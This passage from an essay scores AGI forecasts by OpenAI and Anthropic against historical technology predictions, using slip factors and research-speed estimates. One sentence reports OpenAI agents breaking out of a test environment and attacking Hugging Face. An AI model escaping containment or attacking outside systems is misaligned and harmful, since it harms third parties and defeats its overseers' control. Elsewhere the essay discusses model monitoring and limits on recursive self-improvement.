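where r is its reliability on each step. An agent that is 97 percent reliable finishes the task 5 percent of the time. At 99 percent it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, but the principle is the same. Yann Dubois of OpenAI also credited falling error rates and reinforcement learning on real-world work, in thetranscriptdesk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the models of November 2025 as slightly better in a way that crossed "an invisible capability line".

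This is good evidence for the sufficiency claim, because a reasonable forecaster would have expected agents to stay unreliable if the missing breakthroughs were necessary. But it comes from agents doing well-specified work, mostly programming, where a computer can check the result. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. By July 2026, the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours.

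METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50 percent success rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. Wiblin also found that models still struggled with messier work, such as running a real café. AGI might require continual learning even if programming does not.

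### Altman's claim and the agents of 2025

By January 2025, OpenAI had strong private evidence that training models to reason was working. It had released o1 and, in December, announced a much stronger successor, o3. Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also sounded certain. Two days before Altman's post, he wrote that he missed doing research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence".

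Most of what made agents useful later that year extended methods OpenAI already had when Altman wrote. His sufficiency claim has therefore held up better so far than the strong reading of de Freitas's. The new training was first shown to work after de Freitas spoke and shortly before Altman did.

Altman's forecast about agents is easier to score. He said that in 2025 they "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". Because he said "may", he would not strictly have been wrong if no agents had appeared.

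The first half of the prediction, that agents would join the workforce, only just came true. Programmers began to hand agents whole projects in November and December. If that counts as joining the workforce, the slip factor is about 0.9.

The second half was late, even at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day. Agents' total running time overtook the researchers' own working time only in June 2026 or soon after. If that date marks a material change in output, the slip factor is about 1.4. Most companies probably changed later than OpenAI.

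In August 2026, Altman explained part of the delay. He said that when GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he had expected it to upend the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. As an example, he said he still clicks through his email and copies and pastes as he has for 20 years, even though OpenAI has a coding agent called Codex, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). Seeing unreleased models does little to help insiders predict this kind of delay.

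### The AI research intern

In October 2025, Altman gave two more dates, saying it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. These goals were the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

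On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On that basis, the slip factor is about 0.9. Altman repeated the claim at OpenAI's developer conference later that month, saying "We now have an AI research intern", which is also the title of Constantin's report (2026).

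Altman had not specified in October what an intern would have to do, and OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and announced the result. Its evidence was mixed. Agents were succeeding more often on tasks of several lengths, but another AI system judged most of those outcomes, and the analysis excluded uncertain ones. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those interventions don't disqualify the agents as interns, since interns work under direction, but they leave the claim about tasks lasting several days poorly supported.

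An update in November showed similar results. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in the software that runs models. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing results that show its intern's uneven performance.

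Outsiders argued mostly about what OpenAI's numbers meant. OpenAI said its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) objected that the figure measures how long agents run, not how much they discover. The objection is correct, since an agent that runs all night on a failed idea adds to the total. OpenAI itself warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures.

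The 2028 goal is much harder. Kahn explains that an automated researcher would choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents did in August. OpenAI reports "strong progress", and the deadline is more than a year away.

That date also depends on safety. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on whether developers can monitor their models. The company also admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. If safety concerns slow OpenAI down, it could miss March 2028 even if its methods work. Unlike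 the planners of fusion power in 1976, Altman did not give a separate date for each set of conditions.

Willison joked that recursive self-improvement was OpenAI's "new AGI". The change of target helps forecasters, because it is easier to test whether an AI system can do a researcher's job than whether it is generally smarter than people.

### Sounding closer, without a date

Altman's claims about how near AGI is have become more dramatic. In December 2025, he wrote in *Ten years* that OpenAI was "almost certain" to build superintelligence within ten years. According to 龙, he said in July 2026 that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, though he added that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported that he said in December that the next class of models would be the smartest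 thing humanity knows of in the universe.

A few days later, Altman said on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also called for limits on how fast and how far AI self-improvement may go. He was not very confident that people would be fine without such limits.

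The statement about superintelligence is the only one of these with a deadline, December 2035. "Very close" and "on the eve" show that Altman has become more confident, but nobody will be able to calculate a slip factor for them.

### What the pretraining data add

OpenAI has also published data that outsiders can analyse. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress and base safety standards on it. He disclosed OpenAI's own figures, although they showed competitors where the company stood. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts each loss into the probability that a model typically gives to the correct continuation, assuming natural logarithms.

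| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 percent |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47 percent |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50 percent |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to data from 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with 2.7 years at the old one.

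The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as evidence from inside a laboratory that pretraining still works. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden bend might come from how OpenAI measured the loss. thezvi doubted this but noted that the test set, drawn from OpenAI's own code, was small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons if it did not correct for the change.

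If the acceleration is real, it could come from scale or from new ideas. The scaling law gives a rough check. With Kaplan's exponent, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 requires

(0.91 ÷ 0.76)^20 ≈ 37 times the computing power

Wiblin reports that the world's supply of computing power for AI is tripling every year. At that rate, it grows 27-fold in three years and 47-fold in three and a half. OpenAI could therefore have achieved most of the improvement since GPT-4 by spending its larger supply on pretraining, after years of concentrating on other training. The bend would then be a delayed result of the bet on scale. But the exponent in this calculation came from ordinary web text rather than code, so better methods can't be ruled out. Thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks that more efficient use of computing power explains a very large part of the recent acceleration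 in AI research.

OpenAI expects new methods to matter more from now on. It says AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of "fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027, like the recent avalanche in mathematics. That would make rapid progress more likely, but OpenAI's hope for fundamental advances is not a claim that only engineering remains.

The loss is also a poor measure of how near AGI is. It barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while models learned to reason and to work as agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The same uncertainty applies to what OpenAI expects at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

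### The score in December 2026

| Claim | Made in | Time allowed | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models will keep gaining abilities | 2017 to 2022 | No date | Right | Not applicable |
| Only scale remains (de Freitas) | May 2022 | No date | Doubtful on the strong reading, plausible on the weak one | Not applicable |
| OpenAI knows how to build AGI | January 2025 | No date | Undecided, but more credible than when Altman made it | Not applicable |
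| Agents join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | 12 months | First half met, second half late | 0.9 and about 1.4 |
| AGI during the president's term | January 2025 | 48 months | Depends on the definition | 0.4 or still open |
| AI research intern | October 2025 | 11 months | Met by OpenAI's own measurements | About 0.9 |
| Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | 29 months | Not yet due | Open |

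The definition of AGI makes the largest difference. If AGI means systems that are generally smarter than humans, and Brockman is right that the AGI era began with GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI got there in 20 months, which gives the slip factor of 0.4. In that case, Altman's sufficiency claim was also right, unless the pretraining gains of 2026 depended on an unplanned discovery. If the charter's definition includes physical work, AI does not yet meet it, and Altman's date remains open until January 2029.

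OpenAI's plan to automate research could make the sufficiency claim harder to score. Suppose today's methods fall short of AGI, but an automated researcher finds the missing idea in 2028. The strong reading of Altman's claim would be false, because OpenAI would have needed a discovery it did not have in January 2025. But OpenAI would have been counting on its system to make such discoveries, which fits the weak reading.

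## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

Altman said in a January 2025 post that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but he gave no date. Two months later, Anthropic told the White House roughly when to expect "powerful AI", its own term for the goal, without firmly claiming that existing methods would be enough to build it. Most of the forecast period has now passed, with a few months left.

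### What Anthropic predicted

In October 2024, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but might also take much longer. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing this submission, Anthropic made the stronger claim that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed it to Amodei's essay, which doesn't make that claim.

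The difference between "could" and "expect" matters for scoring the forecast, because someone who thinks an event has a 10 percent chance can truthfully say that it could happen, while "expect" suggests more than 50 percent. Anthropic also stated in the submission that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. It therefore sounded nearly certain that powerful AI would be built within four years, but did not make clear how likely it considered this within two.

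The submission listed four properties that powerful AI would have:

1. It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
2. It can use everything a person doing digital work can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
3. It can work through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
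4. It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Amodei's essay set a higher standard. The powerful AI he described would use digital tools more skillfully than the most capable people in the world. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it would probably resemble today's language models but might need a different architecture or different training, so he made only a weak claim that existing methods would be enough.

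### Greenblatt's test

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to check the forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He reasoned that AI systems matching Amodei's description would be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people could
- do virtually all the remote research work of any one company, in most scientific fields
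- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

The systems would not have to do all these jobs at once, since there might not be enough chips. Anthropic would not have to release them either. Greenblatt would count the forecast as false if the systems obviously could do none of these things by the start of July 2027. He thought AI research would be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

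He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50 percent. His own estimate was 6 percent, which already gave some weight to the views of Amodei and others who expected powerful AI soon. He knew of only two people at Anthropic who expected it by early 2027, Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

Greenblatt relied mainly on METR's time horizons, which had been growing exponentially for years. If the trend continued, models at the end of 2026 would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. He guessed that their time horizons on real engineering work inside an AI company would be about half as long, because that work is messier than METR's tests.

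Anthropic had published no forecasts for the months in between, so Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, and compressed its timeline to about 60 percent of its length. That produced these checkpoints:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (starting point) | 1.3 times | Usually completes 1.5-hour engineering tasks |
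| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes one-day tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Not applicable | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not applicable | Does virtually all AI research |

Going from 1.5 hours to two working weeks (80 hours) in eight months takes log₂(80 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 5.7 doublings, or one about every six weeks. The METR trend implied about eight hours on company tasks by December 2026, which is 2.4 doublings in 14 months, or one about every six months.

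Greenblatt also expected delays after AI could do most engineering. Full automation requires beating the best engineers at the hardest tasks, while METR compares models with engineers who are merely good. He thought getting from automated engineering to powerful AI could take another one to four years.

Supporters of the forecast replied that AI might speed up its own development early, that developers might learn to scale reinforcement learning better, or that someone might make a major breakthrough. Greenblatt answered that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happen roughly once a decade. He had more sympathy for the argument that a trend based on coding agents might be unreliable because they had barely worked 18 months earlier.

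These checkpoints are Greenblatt's reconstruction, and Anthropic never adopted them. They assume fairly smooth progress. Missing one would make the forecast less likely to come true, but a sudden advance could still make it correct.

### How 2026 compared

In March, progress was only slightly behind the checkpoint. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimates that at the start of April, AI made engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Greenblatt also estimates that Anthropic's best model matched a typical engineer on the company's internal engineering tasks when they were about five hours long. This comparison was harder for the model than the checkpoint's one-day tasks because the engineer already knew the code.

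Greenblatt's own forecast had been further off, in the other direction. He had expected research engineering to be 1.75 times as fast at the end of 2026. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, in April, he estimated that it had already reached about that speed.

Time horizons also grew faster than he had expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR's tests could measure. On Greenblatt's trend, models would have reached 16 hours at the end of the year. Wiblin found that time horizons had been doubling every four months since mid-2024, instead of every seven. Even so, halving 16 hours gives eight hours on company tasks, a tenth of what the June checkpoint required. If Mythos Preview's true time horizon was five times METR's minimum, the same halving gives 40 hours,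 still only half the requirement.

Models were well ahead of METR's measurements, though, on software engineering tasks that need few new ideas and that a computer can check quickly and cheaply. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that by March, models could complete such tasks half the time even when they would take a person between a month and several years. He had expected their time horizon on this work to be about four times METR's figure, but it now appeared to be about 20 times that figure.

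This happened because an agent that can test its own work can find and correct its mistakes. A single error no longer makes a 100-step task fail, and a longer task mainly takes more time. Each doubling of the time horizon can then be easier than the last. In November, Greenblatt had thought this effect was unlikely to become strong enough in time to help Anthropic's forecast. He now believed it had already begun for easily checked software.

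He therefore raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. His median date for a weaker milestone was still early 2031. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

### Are engineers four times as productive?

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI. If that estimate were right, the company would have passed the June checkpoint for speed three months early. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Todd was also sceptical in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

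Greenblatt suggested a better measure of the speed-up from AI in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It is how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off. This is usually lower than the speed-up people report, because they use AI for extra work that it makes easy.

For example, an engineer spends four days of the week on her usual work and one day using AI to produce charts that would take her nine days by hand. Without AI, the week's work would take 13 days instead of five, so AI seems to make her 2.6 times as productive. But if the charts are worth only two days of her usual work, she has produced six days' worth of value in five, which makes her 1.2 times as productive.

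By this measure, Greenblatt estimated that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as productive overall. The difference matters because the path to powerful AI by early 2027 depends on AI accelerating AI research. In his rough model, if AI makes staff S times as productive and the computing power for experiments stays the same, then

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × S^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computing power for experiments. The final third is progress from training models with more computing power, which faster staff do not increase. A fourfold gain makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, while a gain of 1.55 times makes it only about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent, and with values from 0.3 to 0.7, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

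### Mathematics and messier work

Some of the best evidence for Anthropic's forecast comes from mathematics. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that models were starting to make progress on unsolved problems. By July, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, and Wiblin counted the result among the year's main pieces of evidence about AGI.

Amodei's first example of what powerful AI could do was to prove unsolved theorems, so models have clearly reached that part of his description. Greenblatt's checkpoints did not include this because they covered only engineering. But computers can check proofs, as they can check much software, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for AI. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about what AI can do in biology, where researchers often have to wait for slow experiments and interpret messy results.

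Work that depends on judgement went less well. In early 2026, Greenblatt built a system of agents to carry out small AI safety projects. It managed fairly straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but the agents often made poor choices or rated poor results as good. He also asked the system to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised well. He tentatively estimated that it made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments because it was not very good at finding better ideas.

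These were one researcher's experiments, and developers have built better models since. But people can do this kind of research remotely, and powerful AI should be able to do nearly all of it. The December checkpoint also looks far off at OpenAI, whose agents in November were still failing most complex coding tasks in the software that runs its models.

Anthropic itself described a similar gap in the middle of the year. Its AI, Claude, was excellent at well-defined experiments but much weaker at deciding which problems were worth working on. In one experiment, Claude Mythos Preview made code that trains a small AI model run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

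That judgement may be improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researchers' choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked only the researchers' poor choices, the result doesn't show that Claude's judgement is generally better than theirs.

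The table compares the required properties with the public evidence in December 2026.

| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nobel-level ability in most disciplines | Strong evidence in mathematics, much less in most other fields |
| Use of digital tools | Largely met in the submission's wording, but not to Amodei's standard |
| Independent work for days or weeks | Met for easily checked software, but not for messier work |
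| Control of physical equipment | Possible through software, but hard to judge how well |
| Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Speed plausible on some tasks, number of copies impossible to judge from outside |

Anthropic describes one incident in which Claude took about two hours to find the cause of a widespread crash, a job that would normally take two to three days. Counting eight-hour days, that is 8 to 12 times human speed, though it is a single case that Anthropic chose. The number of copies Anthropic could run depends on how much computing power it could spare, which outsiders can only estimate.

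### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, Amodei also made a forecast with a much earlier deadline. Redwood Research quotes him as saying that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (June to September 2025) and might be writing "essentially all" of it within a year (by around March 2026).

He did not say whose code he meant, and the verdict depends on it:

| Whose code | 90 percent by September 2025 | Essentially all by March 2026 |
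|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's products | Unclear, but reached by January 2026 | Unclear |
| All code merged at Anthropic | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| The software industry | Missed | Almost certainly missed |
| All code, including throwaway scripts | Probably missed | No reliable count |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. That was ten months after the forecast, so the slip factor is at most 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 measured against six months, or 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 against three. In May 2026, Anthropic reported only that Claude had written more than 80 percent of all the code its staff merged into its codebase. If that share was still below 90 percent, the slip factor for merged code is at least 14 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.3 against six months.

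Anthropic's staff adopted coding agents early, so the rest of the industry was almost certainly further behind. Throwaway scripts raise AI's share of the code, because people are more willing to let AI write code they will use only once. But "a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code" sounds like a claim about programming in general, and by that standard Amodei was too early. He did say "may", so that part of his forecast was never a firm prediction.

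Amodei still foresaw a very large change. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. A forecaster who expected that share to stay small would have been much less accurate than he was.

Even a correct forecast about lines of code would be weak evidence about useful output. Suppose each engineer still writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, and AI adds 7,000 more. AI's share is then 87.5 percent, and the total has grown eightfold. Anthropic's typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

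Engineers also spend much of their time in meetings, designing systems and reviewing work. If writing code takes 30 percent of an engineer's time and AI does 90 percent of that instantly, the speed-up is

1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03) ≈ 1.37

In autumn 2025, Anthropic's employees said AI was speeding them up by 20 to 40 percent. Greenblatt thought AI was probably writing most of their committed code at the time.

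### What would count as failure

Amodei has become more cautious about the date. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that there was "a decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few. His earliest date had therefore moved from 2026 to 2027, and he left room for a much later one. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that he now expected people alive today to see AI research "end-to-end automated".

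Anthropic has also become more open about whether its methods are sufficient. *When AI builds itself* says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could give AI the judgement to choose its own research problems, though it considers progress unlikely to stall for lack of a new idea. Anthropic's timeline of AI development gives the date when AI can build its own successors only as "20XX?".

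Under Greenblatt's test, the forecast will have failed if, in July 2027, AI research still depends on human researchers and AI systems obviously can't take over remote scientific or office work. Failure is the likelier outcome on the public evidence as of December 2026. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model until January, which leaves less time for another large advance. If Anthropic keeps its best models to itself, outsiders may have to wait longer to judge the forecast. Its failure would not settle the separate claim that powerful AI will exist by January 2029.

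A miss would be only modest evidence against Anthropic's view, because even a forecast of 50 percent should fail half the time. Greenblatt's 6 percent implies a 94 percent chance of a miss, so the likelihood ratio in favour of his view would be

0.94 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.9

If Anthropic meant only a 25 percent chance, a miss would give a ratio of about 1.3, which hardly favours either view. If powerful AI arrives on time, the ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 8 in Anthropic's favour, or about 4 if it meant 25 percent.

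## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anthropic's forecast has a few months left, but the dates given in most of the earlier claims have passed. The table compares claims from each field as of December 2026. Where a speaker gave a range of dates, it uses the latest one, except for Cockcroft, where it uses his stated best guess. The last two columns show scores for the sufficiency claim.

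| Claim | Time forecast | Time taken | Slip factor | Methods in hand enough? | Unplanned discovery needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 10 years | 39.5 years | 4.0 | Yes | No |
| Machines able to do any human work (Simon, 1960) | 20 years | Open after 66 years | At least 3.3 | Very doubtful | Probably |
| Cyc ready to learn by reading (Lenat and Guha, 1990) | 5 years | Open after 36 years | At least 7.2 | No | Yes |
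| Uranium bomb (MAUD Committee, 1941) | 2.5 years | 4 years | 1.6 | Yes | No |
| Nuclear-powered ship (Compton's committee, 1941) | 4 years | 13.7 years | 3.4 | Yes | No |
| Fusion power (Cockcroft, 1958) | 20 years | Open after 69 years | At least 3.4 | Not the pinch | Probably |
| Fusion ignition (National Ignition Facility, 2009) | 3.5 years | 13.7 years | 3.9 | Yes | No |
| Commercial driverless cars (Google, 2015) | 5 years | 4.8 years | 1.0 | Yes | No |
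| Car that drives itself anywhere (Musk, 2015) | 2 years | Open after 11 years | At least 5.5 | Doubtful | Disputed |
| Tesla robotaxis (Musk, 2019) | 20 months | 81 months | 4.0 | No, the cars needed a new computer | Disputed |
| Agents change companies' output (Altman, 2025) | 12 months | 17 months, at OpenAI | 1.4 | Yes | No |
| AI research intern (Altman, 2025) | 11 months | 10 months, by OpenAI's measurements | 0.9 | Yes | No |
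| AGI (Altman, 2025) | 48 months | 20 months or open, depending on the definition | 0.4 or open | Undecided | Undecided |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic, 2025) | 24 months | Not yet due | Open | Undecided | Undecided |

For chess, the clock runs from Simon's speech in November 1957 to Deep Blue's victory in May 1997:

39.5 ÷ 10 ≈ 4.0

For the bomb, it runs from the MAUD Committee's report in July 1941 to the Trinity test in July 1945, and the committee had allowed until the end of 1943:

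4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30 percent of the time forecast (a slip factor between 0.7 and 1.3). Only two of the 12 claims that have fallen due pass that test, the Google and research intern claims. The other ten were late, but in seven of the 12, the methods the speaker had in mind were enough.

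Insiders in these cases were therefore better at judging the method than the date. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar pattern in a larger sample. Events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

The recent AI claims look good partly because they are too recent to have slipped far. Altman set the goal of a research intern in October 2025, so even if OpenAI had still not reached it, the slip factor would be only 14 ÷ 11 ≈ 1.3. The slip factor for Simon's forecast about human work has had 66 years to grow.

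### Two projects that kept their dates

In February 1961, a NASA group under George Low wrote in a plan, reprinted in NASA's *Project Apollo*, that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" for a safe flight to the Moon. The group expected a landing between 1968 and 1970 at a cost of about $7 billion, according to the history *Chariots for Apollo*. Astronauts landed in July 1969, a slip factor of about 1. But within months of the plan, NASA's head had told Congress that Apollo would cost $20 billion to $40 billion.

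The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a promise to Congress that it would finish by the end of 2005 for about $3 billion. Many scientists doubted it, but NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) reports that the project finished in April 2003 for $2.7 billion. This gives a slip factor of about 0.8. The project's leaders had counted on better technology, which arrived so quickly that they revised their first five-year plan early, according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

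### What separates the claims that held up

The bomb's designers and Low's group could both calculate or test most of the remaining steps separately. The biggest unknowns for Low's group were the effects of radiation and long weightlessness on a crew, since no American had yet been weightless for more than a minute. The group named the satellites, probes or experiments that should settle each question before anyone built the lunar spacecraft.

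The National Ignition Facility is the main exception, because its scientists could simulate the whole process but their simulations were too optimistic. OpenAI is an exception in the other direction, because nobody could calculate which abilities a larger model would have, yet the bet on scale succeeded. Testing a real part of the system seems to be a better sign of success than simulating all of it.

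A measured trend towards the goal also helps forecasters. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, Albright (2002) checked a set of forecasts from 1967 and judged about 80 percent of those on computers and communications correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributed this to the fact that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

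The bomb is an exception to this rule, because there were no small atomic explosions from which to plot a trend. Cyc is another, because a trend is useful only if it tracks the result people want. Lenat's team entered statements much faster than planned, but the number of statements measured the team's work and indicated little about how close Cyc was to learning by reading. ZETA's neutron count misled physicists in much the same way.

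A system's success in part of its intended domain is good evidence only when the untried part resembles the part that works. Google had been testing cars on public roads for six years when it hoped to commercialise them by 2020, and it succeeded on a small scale. The Logic Theorist and Tesla's motorway software also worked, but the rest of the domain was much harder, because of the combinatorial explosion for the Logic Theorist and rare situations for Tesla. The uranium bomb, by contrast, had never worked at any size before 1945.

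Money comes closest to being a requirement. All the claims that came near their dates had rich backers, as did Apollo and the Human Genome Project. Compton's committee provides a rough natural experiment, because in 1941 it forecast both a bomb and a nuclear-powered ship within about four years. The government paid whatever the bomb cost and got it on time, but it gave the ship a much lower priority, and the ship took more than three times as long as forecast. Still, ignition missed its date despite the money spent on it, and a budget helps only if the backer will also pay for overruns.

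A clearly defined target mainly makes a claim's score more trustworthy, and is a poor guide to whether the claim will come true. Chess has the most exact target in the table and a slip factor of 4. The research intern has one of the loosest targets and a slip factor of 0.9, with OpenAI as the judge. The Human Genome Project met its own definition of a finished sequence, which allowed for almost 400 gaps that no available technology could read reliably. Someone who took the promise to mean every letter of the genome would have called it unfulfilled in 2003.

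The claims also differ in how many routes to the goal they allowed. Low's group described two ways to reach the Moon, refuelling in Earth orbit or flying directly on a huge rocket, and NASA used neither. It instead left the return vehicle in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down, as John Houbolt and his colleagues had argued for in an October 1961 report for NASA. This greatly reduced the weight that had to leave Earth. The forecast held up because it didn't depend on a particular route. Cyc and Tesla's 2019 robotaxis each depended on one method or machine, and had no alternative when it proved inadequate. Fusion is the exception, since physicists have tried many designs and still have no power station.

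No single feature separates the claims in the table that held up from those that didn't. The best combination is probably remaining steps that people can test separately and a backer who will pay for overruns. The atomic bomb project and Apollo had both. OpenAI and Anthropic have plenty of money and several measured trends, but they have no agreed target, and nobody can write a complete list of the steps that remain before AGI.

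### Why a dozen famous cases prove little

Simon's chess forecast is famous because it failed. Forecasts that come true on time make duller stories, so any list drawn from memory will contain too many failures.

Someone with the opposite aim could pick cases that make insiders look far too cautious. Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting* examines a list of such cases that Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky had used. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew two years later, a slip factor of 0.04. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was in charge of the first reactor. Asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent. Aird points out that this may have been a reasonable estimate, since one in ten events given that probability should happen.

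Aird also explains why hand-picked cases are weak evidence of the experts' overall record. Suppose insiders have published 10,000 dated claims. There would be 100 failures if 99 percent of the claims were right, and 9,900 if only 1 percent were. A writer looking for a dozen failures would find them either way, so finding them has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Random selection would change this completely. If someone drew four claims at random and all four were wrong, the probability of that result would be

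0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 if experts are wrong 99 percent of the time

0.01⁴ = 0.00000001 if they are wrong 1 percent of the time

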